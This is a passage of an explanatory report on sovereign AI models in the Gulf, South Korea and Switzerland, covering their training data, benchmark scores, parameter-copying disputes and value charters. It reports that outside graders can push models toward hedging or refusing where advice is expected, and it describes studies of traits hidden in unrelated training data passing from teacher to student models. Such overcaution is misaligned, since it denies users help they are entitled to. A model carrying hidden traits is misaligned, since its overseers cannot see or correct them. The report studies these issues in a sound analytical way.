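where θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ are the parameters after each run. The merged model's average on a set of Arabic tests was 66.6 per cent, compared with 63.3 for Gemma 3, and its English average hardly changed. Fanar-27B had therefore read a good deal of translated English before its training as an assistant began.

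### Where the examples came from

The Jais 2 team used more than 20 million pairs of requests and answers for instruction tuning. Arabic speakers wrote the original material for many of the pairs about culture. The team collected 427,337 poems, along with recipes and traditional interpretations of dreams, and inserted them into templates to make requests and answers. It also prepared 150,890 examples on Islamic questions, less than 1 per cent of the total, each with a disclaimer about the limits of an AI's answer.

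The other examples included open Arabic datasets, machine-generated requests and answers in both languages, and rewritten examples from the first Jais. Where Arabic examples were scarce, the team translated English ones. It also built general instruction sets for two dialects, Moroccan and Egyptian, partly by translating Tülu, a widely used open collection. Although the model comes from the Gulf, there is no such set for Gulf Arabic, which appears mainly in exercises on translation and identifying dialects.

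Fanar-27B depended even more visibly on other models. Abbas and colleagues had a language model score public instruction data for quality, values and cultural fit, then kept the best examples and translated them all into Arabic. For new examples, they used models from Alibaba (Qwen), Google (Gemma), Meta (Llama) and Mistral to write requests, answers and conversations. Qwen models also wrote step-by-step reasoning in Arabic, which Abbas and colleagues call "native Arabic reasoning traces", using "native" to describe the language.

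The team did have local information. It grouped the answers that Fanar's users had flagged as unsuitable and used the groups to design new examples on family, religion, public conduct and regional politics. It also drew on PALM, a public, human-annotated dataset. Language models then wrote suitable and unsuitable answers for each theme, so that preference tuning could teach Fanar to favour the suitable ones. Much of the wording of those suitable answers came from foreign models.

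Abbas and colleagues claim that Fanar has "no dependency on external AI providers" and that closed commercial models have no influence on how it behaves in use. But they list OpenAI's GPT-4o among the models that judged and filtered its training data. Choosing which examples to keep can influence the finished model, even if GPT-4o isn't used after training.

Developers in the region commonly use translated training examples. *Jais 2* describes earlier projects, including ALLaM and the first Fanar, as combining native Arabic examples with translated English ones. *Hala Technical Report* (2025), on another family of Arabic models, includes the instructions given to the translating model. One tells it to "Reply ONLY with the Arabic translation", which does not allow it to replace an example that makes little sense to an Arab reader.

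The Fanar team added a second pass that changed cultural references but kept the meaning. This can fix names and holidays, but it is less likely to change an assumption built into the question. For example, the pass could add Arabic names to a request for advice on telling one's parents about moving out, but leave in the assumption that the decision belongs to the child alone.

### What examples teach besides facts

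Whoever writes the requests decides which problems the assistant practises on. Questions written for one country can also be reused in another. A safety test that the Jais team used took about 2,700 of its 5,800 questions from a Chinese dataset. Translators turned them into English and then into Arabic, and editors adapted them to the region, for instance by changing the name Haoran to Omar. Arabic speakers wrote the other 3,100 or so.

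Models also learn tone and layout from examples. In a sample conversation, a user asks Jais 2 how to say "How are you?" in different Arabic dialects. The reply has five numbered sections, a list of "Important Notes" in bold, sample sentences and a closing remark that the list should be a good starting point. American chatbots use a similar format, but the similarity alone cannot show where Jais learned it. Using models as graders can also encourage long answers, because such models have a known preference for them. Abbas and colleagues gave their judges special instructions to counter this preference.

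The Jais team handed even more of the decision to a foreign or at least unnamed system in preference tuning. It collected more than 200,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Jais answered a request, and a "frontier LLM", which the team does not identify, criticised the answer and supplied a preferred one. Direct preference optimisation then adjusts the model to reduce this quantity for each pair:

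loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − log(π(l) / π₀(l)) ] )

Here w is the preferred answer and l is the other one. π is the probability the model now gives an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The team set β, which controls the strength of the effect, to 0.1. At the start π equals π₀, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training makes the preferred answer 20 times as likely as before and makes the other answer half as likely, the bracket is about 3.7, σ(0.37) is 0.59, and the loss falls to 0.53.

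The calculation uses the choice of preferred answer without checking it. If the outside model tends to choose answers with a certain amount of hedging, or refusals where an Arab reader would expect advice, training pushes Jais in the same direction. Training could equally pass on better grammar and more careful reasoning, which is presumably why the team used the outside model.

A model trained on another assistant's answers can learn a false account of its origins, because those answers may include that assistant's name. The model cannot observe who built it, so it relies on its training text unless its developers tell it. The Jais team wrote a system prompt, instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, which gives the name Jais, the mountain it comes from and the three organisations that made the model. A correct answer to "Who made you?" is therefore little evidence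 of where the rest of the model's behaviour came from.

Cleaning the data removes only the traces that people think to look for. The Fanar team filtered out machine-written examples that switched into Chinese, but a filter for Chinese characters cannot detect an attitude expressed in good Arabic.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues suggests that some traits can pass from one model to another without any visible sign in the data, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises how it works. A researcher instructs a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, then has it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". A student model trains on these numbers, which never mention cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes picks the cat.

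Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the teacher and student shared a base model. They observed it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Schrodi and colleagues found it in a small Gemma 3 model. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, the effect may be much less general than it first seemed.

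This is an unlikely route into Jais 2 because it requires a shared base, and the developers of Jais 2 started from random parameters. It is also unlikely for a model like Sarvam-M where its teachers came from a different family. Fanar-27B, however, shared a base with one of the models that wrote its examples, Google's own assistant version of Gemma 3 27B. Fanar had already gone through a long second round of pretraining by then, and several other models also wrote examples for it, which may have weakened or removed any such effect. Finding out would take an experiment, such as training two copies of Fanar that differ only in whether Gemma or an unrelated model wrote the examples.

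Ordinary imitation is the bigger concern for all these models, because it doesn't require the student and teacher to share a base model. A student can copy the openings, caveats and refusals of any teacher whose answers it trains on.

### Rules that the developers wrote themselves

The Jais team chose some of the values in its training data rather than inheriting them all. It generated about 116,000 questions and answers on safety, including 66,000 on regional subjects such as elections, migrant labour, wars and minority rights. It divided the subjects into 30 types and wrote instructions for answering each. On territorial disputes, answers should be balanced, fairly represent the country's legal and historical claims, and promote peaceful solutions. On social inequality, they should refer to government programmes where relevant, support the views of marginalised people if data backs them,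 and note the risk of disunity. If the model generating the answers could not follow the instructions safely and accurately, it had to refuse.

Jais also has a safety system prompt, with separate Arabic and English versions. Only the Arabic version requires complete neutrality on political and cultural topics, with short, general answers that avoid details and name no parties or points of view. The English version forbids hateful or defamatory content about any person, group, city or country and tells the model to refuse harmful requests briefly and politely. If Jais gives blander political answers in Arabic, the cause may be the neutrality instruction rather than anything it learned from Arabic text.

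The safety test with the adapted Chinese questions scores answers to regional questions from both a governmental and an oppositional perspective. The prompt raised the share of answers judged safe from 88.7 to 99.1 per cent for the governmental perspective and from 93.3 to 99.8 per cent for the oppositional one.

A high score here does not show that Arabs share the views expressed. For regional disputes, one scoring criterion is whether the answer confirms the country's narrative and its sovereign rights. Another can be met by either a refusal or an "unbiased, politically correct response". The Jais team introduced that wording because the original test had marked many harmless answers as unsafe. The judge was GPT-5, an American model. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B scored 97.4 and 99.3 without any Gulf prompt, so the cautious style that scores well on this test is not specific to Arabic models.

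### Arabic text and Arabic preferences

Training a model only on Arabic text does not necessarily prevent these problems. In *Having Beer after Prayer?* (2023), Naous and colleagues found that Arabic-only models were biased toward Western entities, such as foods and names. The title gives an example of a Western choice that doesn't fit its setting, since Islam forbids alcohol. Those models are old and much smaller than the current Gulf models, so the results do not show that Jais 2 has the same bias.

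AceGPT, another project from 2023, used a reward model, a second model that scores answers during preference tuning, and tuned it towards local values. In principle, this addresses the weakness of the Jais method, where an outside model supplies the preferred answers. But the result still depends on whose judgements the reward model learned. A reward model trained on another assistant's judgements about Arab values would reproduce those judgements.

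The project also produced ACVA, a test of Arab culture and values that other teams adopted. Bari and colleagues list it among the tests on which ALLaM set a record. Fanar-27B scored 82.7 on it, 3 points more than the older Fanar Prime, which has a third as many parameters.

AceGPT's successor does not stand out on later tests. *Jais 2* reports that AceGPT-v2-8B scored 47.8 per cent on the cultural part of AraDice, above the 40.0 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. On ArabCulture, a test of cultural common sense, it scored 35.5, below Llama's 37.2. These scores reflect the whole model rather than the reward model alone, so they do not show whether tuning preferences locally works.

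### Gulf and foreign models on the same tests

*CamelEval* (2024) requires an Arabic assistant's answers to suit the norms of an Arab audience, but most newer comparisons cover only language and local knowledge.

On the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, a set of tests mainly of knowledge and language, Jais 2 70B averaged 79.4 per cent over six tests and Llama 3.3 70B averaged 74.2. *State-of-the-Art Arabic Language Modeling with Sparse MoE Fine-Tuning and Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2026) presents an Arabic version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, that did about as well as Jais, averaging 79.1 on the same six tests. In that paper, Falcon-H1-Arabic-34B averages 75.5. The two papers report almost identical figures for Llama 3.3, which suggests that their results are comparable.

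The next table gives the Jais team's figures for the percentage of correct answers on tests more closely tied to culture. PalmX covers Islamic culture. The last two columns come from the team's own test on Arab cooking, which includes questions about where a dish comes from and whether it complies with religious rules.

| Model | AraDice (culture) | ArabCulture | Questions in dialect | PalmX | Origin of dishes | Religious rules on food |
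|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 2 70B (UAE) | 50.6 | 80.9 | 67.3 | 89.6 | 85.0 | 50.0 |
| Falcon-H1-34B (UAE) | 48.3 | 78.1 | 69.5 | 84.6 | not given | not given |
| Qwen2.5-72B (China) | 48.9 | 79.9 | 71.6 | 85.3 | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (US) | 49.4 | 75.3 | 66.7 | 86.8 | 58.3 | 56.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B (US) | 52.2 | 58.8 | 57.9 | 81.8 | 55.8 | 82.6 |

Jais 2 is ahead on knowledge of Islam, far ahead on the origin of dishes, and very slightly ahead of Qwen on ArabCulture. The models are too close to rank on AraDice. The spacing of the AraDice scores suggests that the test has 180 questions, in which case Gemma answered only three more correctly than Jais.

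Jais 2 did surprisingly badly on religious rules. It had trained on 150,890 Islamic examples and beat Gemma on PalmX, but it judged only half of the food questions correctly, while Gemma judged more than four-fifths correctly. Judging from the scores, this part of the test has only about 92 questions, but the gap is too large to be explained by chance. As with Sarvam-M and Indian etiquette, knowing about a culture did not guarantee that the model would apply its rules.

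Jais had its largest lead on questions about the meaning of dreams, where it scored 85.4 per cent, compared with 62.3 for Falcon and 46.7 for Llama 3.3. This lead is probably its least informative, because the team collected the interpretations from a few classical authorities and two websites for both training and testing. A model trained on those sources would have an advantage over models that were not, whatever else they had learned about Arab culture.

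The smaller Jais 2 scored 52.4 on ArabCulture, a test of Arab common sense, while an older Jais of similar size scored 67.6. Hala-9B, from the family whose developers translated English instructions into Arabic so literally, scored 74.2. Translated examples evidently don't always prevent a good score on this test.

Fanar Prime, which appears in these tests as Fanar-1-9B, allows a comparison between an adapted model and Google's assistant from the same base.

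| Test | Gemma 2 9B | Fanar-1-9B |
|---|---|---|
| ArabCulture | 34.3 | 59.0 |
| AraDice (culture) | 40.0 | 41.7 |
| PalmX (Islamic culture) | 72.8 | 80.1 |
| Islamic inheritance law | 38.9 | 35.9 |
| Arabic poetry | 49.7 | 60.1 |
| Origin of dishes | 22.5 | 42.5 |
| Religious rules on food | 28.3 | 14.1 |

Qatar's training seems to have added knowledge, especially of poetry, Islamic culture and regional food. A plausible reason, as with Japan's Swallow, is the amount of local text, which made up about 40 per cent of a collection of a trillion tokens. The gain on ArabCulture is less certain than it looks, because Gemma 2 and two unrelated models all scored exactly 34.3. This suggests that Gemma 2 kept choosing the same option, which would make its score a poor measure of its knowledge. On religious food rules, the score fell below the 20 per cent expected from guessing, and Jais was also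 weak in this area.

The foreign models in these comparisons are all open-weight models from 2024 and 2025. The Jais team tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 on translation and summarising but gives no scores for them on culture. Jais 2 may therefore do better than older open models on Arab culture without doing better than the assistants people in the Gulf can use now.

There is much less evidence on values. The Jais team says one test, Jawaher, measures cultural and stylistic alignment rather than factual accuracy. It scores a model's text by its similarity to a reference text, and all the models, Gulf and foreign, scored between 77 and 82. None of the tests compares a model's opinions with those of Emiratis, Saudis or Qataris in surveys. The tests also treat the Arab world mostly as one culture, although Saudi and Algerian norms differ in the survey that Eriksson and colleagues used. Putting that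 survey's questions to Jais, Falcon, ALLaM and Fanar would show whether a Gulf model can tell the two countries apart, which the American models could not do. It would also show which country the model's default answers resemble.

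## South Korea: a national contest that requires training from scratch

South Korea's Independent AI Foundation Model project is a contest in which the government gives teams of companies processors, data and money, and requires them to train a large general-purpose model from scratch. They may not build on an existing model, as Qatar's developers did when they based Fanar-27B on a Google model because they could not afford to train one of that size themselves. The project has cultural, technological and economic aims, but its rules cover how teams build their models, not what values the models end up with.

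### From fifteen teams to three

The Ministry of Science and ICT announced the contest in June 2025. Fifteen consortia entered, according to *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026). In August the ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. It planned to judge them every six months and drop one team each time until two were left. The total budget is about $350 million, which Kan and colleagues call a rounding error compared with what American laboratories spend.

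In January 2026, the ministry dropped two teams instead of one. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* reported that LG won the first round with 90.2 points out of 100, against an average of 79.7. NC AI came last. Naver Cloud finished in the top four, but the ministry disqualified it for using parameters from a Chinese model. Neither company wanted to try again, and the ministry gave the vacant place to Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 employees.

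On 18 August the ministry eliminated Motif after its first round in the contest, although its model, Motif 3, had the best score of the four on an international index of AI performance. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced, and the government is giving each of them about 1,000 Nvidia B200 processors, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun, a Korean newspaper.

The ministry will choose the two winners in February 2027, Lee Seung-woo reported in November in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중* (2026). It will then give them the first invitations to join a larger "frontier AI" programme, with a planned investment of about 5 trillion won. Also in November, LG released K-EXAONE 2.5, an improved version of its August entry, for free use online. LG aims to finish its next model in January, according to Sports Chosun's *Koo Kwang-mo stresses focus and prioritization in pursuit of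 a “technology supergap”* (2026).

### The independence rule

The ministry defines an independent model as a domestic one whose developer does everything itself, from designing the architecture and assembling the data to initialising the parameters and training the model (quoted in ZDNet Korea's *LG AI연구원·SK텔레콤·업스테이지, 'K-AI' 1차 평가 통과*, 2026). A fine-tuned foreign model does not qualify, and other adapted models, such as India's Sarvam-M, Japan's Swallow or Fanar-27B, would not either.

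Teams may use open-source designs and software, but they must reset the parameters of any pretrained component and retrain it on data they obtained themselves. Kan and colleagues write that the government decided only after the teams had submitted their models that foreign architectures were acceptable and that even auxiliary components needed fresh training. Teams must also comply with the licences of any open-source work they use, and no outside licence may restrict what Korea does with the model.

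Korean academics disagree about how much training from scratch should matter. Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, quotes Lee Seong-yeop of Korea University, who defends the rule because the government wants to use these models in critical infrastructure and cannot accept technological dependence there. Lee Kyung-jeon of Kyung Hee University argues that the important thing is the right to modify and run a model independently, which a country can have without training the model from scratch. Both arguments are about control, and neither professor claims that training from scratch makes a model's values more Korean.

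### Disputes over borrowed parts

Naver was disqualified over a vision encoder, a separate network that turns images into numbers that a language model can process. One of the two models it presented, HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, used the encoder from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, including its trained parameters. Digital Today reported in another article that Naver defended itself by saying it had built the core of its model entirely with its own technology, and that the encoder was only an "optic nerve". According to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026), Naver also told the ministry that it had its own encoder, but only after the evaluation had begun, and the ministry did not take this into account.

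If Naver's account is right, we can infer little about the model's values from the disqualification. An encoder trained mostly on foreign pictures might fail to recognise a Korean dish or ceremony, but opinions on marriage or military service would come mainly from the text Naver used to train the language model.

SK Telecom faced a milder accusation that its model A.X K1 partly resembled one from DeepSeek. The company replied that the resemblance was in the code for running the model, which has no bearing on where the parameters came from. The ministry said its evaluators considered the criticism when scoring the model but did not treat it as grounds for disqualification.

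Upstage faced a more serious accusation. Ko Suk-hyun, who runs another Korean start-up, Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage's Solar Open 100B was a modified version of GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. He cited a cosine similarity of 96.8 per cent between parameters in the two models' normalisation layers. Upstage opened its training records to public inspection on 2 January, and Ko later apologised. The evaluators still faulted Upstage for failing to credit open-source models properly.

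### How to tell whether one model comes from another

Normalisation layers rescale a model's hidden state to keep its numbers at a similar overall size, then multiply each number by a learned factor. Developers usually start these factors at 1, and most stay positive during training.

Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

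where a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares in a. Suppose four factors in one model are 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.0, and the matching factors in another are 1.0, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. The products add up to 4.0 and the squares in each list add up to 4.08, so the similarity is 4.0 / 4.08, or 0.98. This is higher than the figure that Ko reported, yet the two models have adjusted different factors. The score is high only because all the numbers are close to 1.

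Pearson correlation removes this effect by subtracting each list's average before comparing the lists. The lists become −0.2, 0, 0.2, 0 and 0, −0.2, 0, 0.2. Multiplying them entry by entry gives only zeros, so the correlation is zero. In its defence, Upstage said Pearson correlations showed no overlapping patterns between its model and Zhipu's.

The large weight tables, which hold most of a model's parameters, are more informative. Their values are spread on both sides of zero, so two models trained from different random starting points normally have a cosine similarity near 0. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. If it changed the weights 0.3, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.4 to 0.32, −0.19, 0.08 and −0.41, the similarity would still be 0.999. A high similarity across these tables would therefore be strong evidence of copying. A low one would not quite rule it out, because the comparison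 is position by position and a developer can reorder a model's internal units without changing its output.

KoreaTechDesk, a site covering Korean start-ups, reported another Upstage figure, that only 0.0004 per cent of the parameters in the two models were identical. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because fine-tuning can change almost every parameter by a tiny amount, as in the example above, where no weight stayed the same.

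Upstage's training records were better evidence. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed saved copies of the model from different stages of training and logs in which the prediction error started high and fell gradually. If the model had begun with Zhipu's parameters, the error would have been low from the start.

### What earns points

The table shows how the ministry divided the 100 points in August, according to Seo (2026), *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*.

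| Part of the evaluation | Maximum | Average of four teams | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| International benchmarks | 25 | 9.48 | Motif, 11.9 |
| Korean agency's benchmarks | 15 | 13.05 | SK Telecom, 13.4 |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | 28.75 | LG, 29.5 |
| 49 heads of AI start-ups | 15 | 10.53 | SK Telecom, 11.6 |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | 7.03 | LG, 7.6 |

None of these parts compares a model's answers with Korean opinion. The international score comes from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of skills such as coding, scientific reasoning and office work. The National Information Society Agency (NIA) ran the Korean benchmarks, which cover mathematics, knowledge, long documents, safety, reliability, Korean language and following instructions. The safety and language tests might touch on local norms, but the four teams' scores on the NIA benchmarks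 were too close to affect the result much.

The experts gave up to 10 points for strategy and technology, 10 for results and plans, and 15 for the expected benefit to the wider economy. The panel from the general public, selected to reflect the population by age and sex, came closest to giving ordinary Koreans a say. Its members may well have preferred answers that seemed right to them as Koreans, but they controlled only a tenth of the points. Kan and colleagues also complain that outsiders don't know what tasks the users tried or how they judged them, and that the users knew which company had made each model.

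Motif was eliminated despite scoring highest on the international index. Another article by Seo (2026), *모티프 'Motif 3', 독파모 글로벌 평가 '1위'...업스테이지·SK텔레콤 2·3위*, reports that Motif 3 scored 47, Upstage's model 37, SK Telecom's 35 and LG's 31. Because the index counted for 25 points, Motif's 16-point lead over LG was worth only about four points in the contest. Motif came last with both the experts and the users. The Korea Times quoted the vice-minister, Ryu Je-myung, as saying that Motif did less well on usability and applicability.

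Ryu also pointed out that Korean models were catching up. OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로* reports a gap of 16 points between the best Korean model and the best in the world, down from 19 in the first round. But the ministry had just eliminated that Korean model, and the best of the remaining three was 26 points behind.

The scoring seems to have influenced LG's next version. LG had the lowest benchmark score in August, and in November it announced that eight weeks of further training had raised its overall score on 24 measures by more than 70 per cent. On a test of automating office tasks, its score rose from 16.9 to 74.6. The new version supports only Korean and English, down from ten languages, but LG published no Korean benchmark scores for it.

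Some Korean academics want the next round to be scored differently. In a third article by Seo (2026), *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*, Choi Byung-ho of Korea University argues that global benchmarks are not enough, because a sovereign model has to suit Korea's language, culture, manufacturing and security needs. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University would use the international index only as a pass mark, or for at most 20 to 30 per cent of the score. He warns that if it counts for more, Korea will be spending its national budget on improving its position in a foreign ranking.

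### A survey-based test of Korean values

*KorNAT* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a test of Korean social values, predates the contest. Its topics came from reports on social conflict and a year of Korean news. GPT-3.5 drafted questions from news articles, and Korean workers revised them twice. The researchers then surveyed 6,174 Koreans, who answered on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The roughly 4,000 questions received an average of 219 usable responses each, which the researchers weighted by age, gender, education, region and income. Another 6,000 questions test knowledge from the school curriculum.

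A model's score on a question is the share of Koreans who gave the same answer. One version of the score merges the two kinds of agreement and the two kinds of disagreement. If 55 per cent of Koreans agree, 30 per cent disagree and 15 per cent are neutral, a model that agrees scores 0.55 and one that is neutral scores 0.15. Koreans disagree so much that even a model that gave the most popular answer to every question would average only 0.626.

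Another version of the score favours caution. It keeps the five original answers, but where neither side has more than half the responses, "neutral" becomes the only right answer. The choice between the two versions changes which model looks most Korean:

| Model | Agreement with Koreans | Agreement, favouring neutrality on divided questions | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA X (Naver) | 0.318 | 0.414 | 0.707 |
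| PaLM-2 (Google) | 0.532 | 0.302 | 0.664 |
| Gemini Pro (Google) | 0.513 | 0.312 | 0.639 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 0.448 | 0.300 | 0.386 |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | 0.315 | 0.370 | 0.322 |
| Always answering "neutral" | 0.190 | 0.388 | – |

Naver's model knew the most about Korea but agreed with Koreans much less than Google's models did. On the other version of the score, Naver's model came first and was the only one of the seven tested to do better than always answering "neutral". Lee and colleagues conclude that it tends to avoid topics that divide opinion. The results therefore show that Naver's model was more reluctant to take sides, but provide little evidence about which side it would take.

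The researchers also asked the models how someone from Korea, or from the United States, would respond. GPT-3.5's agreement with Koreans rose from 0.435 to 0.503 when it answered for a Korean, and to 0.486 when it answered for an American. Most of the gain therefore came from answering for someone else, perhaps because this made the model more likely to take a position. HyperCLOVA X's published results in this experiment are almost identical to Gemini Pro's in every column, including the error margins, so one set may have been copied by mistake.

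All these models are old, and many of the questions concern Korean news from 2022 and 2023. But the ministry and the NIA hosted the data programme through which Lee and colleagues developed KorNAT, and Naver, SK Telecom and LG joined discussions about its design. The contest's organisers had a survey-based method available and could have paid for a new survey.

Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, compared a model from the contest with a national Korean survey, although the survey was about media use rather than social values. They gave LG's K-EXAONE and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash about 8,000 fictional Korean profiles each and asked the models to answer survey questions as those people. The questions covered services such as YouTube and generative AI, as well as attitudes to new technology. K-EXAONE's estimates differed from the 2024 survey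 results by about 14 percentage points on average, and Gemini's by about 17.

This is a small advantage for the Korean model, but K-EXAONE's errors suggest that it tends to agree whatever the question, a bias that Meyer and colleagues distinguish from real traits. Gemini's errors looked more like stereotypes about age. K-EXAONE also answered with its reasoning switched off, while Gemini used a little reasoning, so the difference may not come from where the companies trained their models. The test measures how well the models imitate Koreans on request, a form of steerability, and does not show what views they express by default.

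### Korean sensitivities in LG's safety training

LG did try to build some local norms into its model. The *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (LG AI Research, 2026) describes a last stage of preference tuning that covers safety, conversation and creative writing. For each request, the model writes several answers, and a combination of fixed rules and automatic grading against written criteria gives each answer a score r. LG then converts the scores to a scale from −1 to +1. Its calculation simplifies to:

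A = 2 (r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min) − 1

where r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest scores in the group. Three answers that score 9, 6 and 3 receive +1, 0 and −1. Training makes the first answer more likely and the last one less likely. Whoever writes the grading criteria therefore has a large influence on the values that the model learns, whether or not it was trained from scratch.

LG measures the result with its own test, KGC-Safety. It has four parts, one of which, "Korean sensitivity", concerns local issues specifically. Wizwand's *Safety Evaluation on KGC-SAFETY (test)* lists the scores:

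| Model | Universal human values | Social safety | Korean sensitivity | Future risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE (LG) | 97.5 | 96.9 | 94.3 | 95.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 94.6 | 96.9 | 86.3 | 90.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 76.0 | 77.5 | 71.0 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.1 | 63.5 | 54.7 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B (LG) | 63.6 | 57.2 | 60.7 | 46.7 |

K-EXAONE had its largest lead over OpenAI's model on Korean sensitivity, which suggests that LG's training taught it something specific to Korea. But LG's earlier model came last on that part, behind two Chinese models and an American one, so being Korean was evidently not enough for a good score. The improvement is probably due in large part to deliberate safety training, although K-EXAONE is also far larger than the earlier model.

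By August, K-EXAONE 2.0 had scored 99.8 on the whole test, according to LG AI Research's *K EXAONE 2.0 750B A37B*. LG wrote both the training criteria and the test, so a high score is to be expected. The score measures how closely the model follows LG's idea of a safe answer, which may differ from what most Koreans think.

### New parameters, shared text

A model that starts from random parameters inherits nothing directly from a foreign base, which is a clear benefit. But everything it learns then comes from its training, and much of the training material may not be Korean.

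LG trained K-EXAONE on 11 trillion tokens in six languages, using 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations. It generated some of the text synthetically to carry specialist knowledge and ways of reasoning from one language into another, so a Korean passage may be based on an English or German source. Upstage, which describes its model as one for "underserved languages", was even more open about relying on synthetic text. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Upstage Solar Team, 2026) describes producing 4.5 trillion tokens of it for a training programme of 20 trillion. If a foreign model generates such text, its leanings can pass into a Korean model through distillation, even if the Korean model's parameters fully meet the ministry's rule.

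Shared engineering is less of a concern. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) cites work by DeepSeek and Google's Gemma team, and LG's report describes K-EXAONE's architecture as inspired by earlier research. A design for arranging layers or a method for updating parameters has no political or moral content. Recipes for instruction and preference tuning can have such content, because they may include another developer's example requests or criteria for a good answer.

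The best reason to expect something distinctively Korean in these models is the text the government provided. Kan and colleagues report that the government spent about $45 million on data in the first round, mostly on Korean books, news articles and broadcasts, which all the teams could use along with some government records. The contest still has a shared data programme, and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges its support for SK Telecom's latest model. LG also used public and institutional material from a state data agency to train K-EXAONE as an assistant, but it turned this material into tasks such as translation and answering questions about documents, which teach a model to understand Korean text more than to share its authors' opinions.

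The results are mixed even on knowledge. K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 84.2 on CLIcK, a test of Korean language and culture, while the three models from other developers in LG's comparison scored between 88.7 and 91.6. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives Upstage's model the highest average on a set of Korean tests that includes CLIcK, ahead of several open-weight models and two of the cheaper American ones, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. Those tests cover knowledge, mathematics, law, finance, medicine and office work, but don't measure what Koreans think is right.

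## Europe: public models and values written down in a charter

The developers of Apertus, a public Swiss model, wrote a charter setting out what the model should treat as a good answer, published the full text and asked residents whether they agreed. South Korea's contest left each company to set its own criteria. Two federal universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. Andrea-Emilio Rizzoli, who directs a Swiss institute for AI research, said in USI's *Apertus* that the team wanted answers that "align with the principles of Swiss democracy".

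### The text that Apertus learned from

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of the model, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The team trained both from scratch on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages. About 40 per cent of the text is not English, a far larger share than in the training data for Japan's LLM-jp-4. But the team kept languages in roughly the same proportions as on the web, so little of this text is specifically Swiss. An appendix lists possible Swiss sources that the team had not used in pretraining.

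Much of the filtering was for legal reasons. The team removed pages from sites that blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, even pages collected years earlier. This removed about 8 per cent of the English text and 4 per cent of the rest. The team also made a judgement about values when it dropped the 5 per cent of documents in nine languages that a classifier rated most toxic. The classifiers had learned mainly from an existing collection labelled for violence and for bias about race, gender, religion and disability, so the labellers' ideas of what is offensive shaped the model before the team applied the charter.

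Instruction tuning used about 4.2 million examples. Of these, 46,170 were for Romansh, a national language with about 60,000 speakers, and 6,179 were for Swiss German dialects. Only 226 were about the charter. The team filtered out company names such as OpenAI and Anthropic, partly so that Apertus would not pick up the style of other assistants. This filter removes only the visible traces, as does Fanar's filter for Chinese characters.

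### The charter and the survey

The project's researchers wrote the charter, and version 1.0 dates from August 2025. Its eleven articles contain 68 clauses. Most deal with matters that any developer of an assistant has to settle, such as accuracy, courtesy, safety and the limits of medical or legal advice. The Swiss influence is clearest in Article 7, on collective decisions, under which the AI should build consensus, prefer local and decentralised solutions, and encourage careful steps over abrupt change. The researchers say they drew on Swiss traditions of neutrality, federalism, multilingualism and direct democracy. They plan to open the charter to revision by other institutions and the public.

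To check public support for the charter, Hernández-Cano and colleagues recruited 163 Swiss residents through Prolific, an online research platform, and a laboratory at ETH Zurich. About 88 per cent passed an attention check. Participants read the articles in random order and said how far a chatbot should follow each one. Excluding neutral answers, agreement ranged from 92.6 per cent for the article on professional advice to 99.4 per cent for the articles on response quality and knowledge. The researchers write that the results give them confidence that the charter "captures shared Swiss values".

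The survey supports only the weaker conclusion that few participants objected to the charter. They were not offered alternative principles, and the survey had no comparison group from another country. People almost anywhere would probably agree that a chatbot should be accurate and avoid harm. The participants were volunteers from an online platform and a university laboratory, not a random sample of the country. The published percentages also don't fit the stated sample of 163, since the smallest, 0.5 per cent, would be less than one person.

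In a second task, participants ranked the articles by importance. They put verified facts and sound reasoning first by a wide margin, and ranked collective decision-making, the most distinctively Swiss article, among the bottom three.

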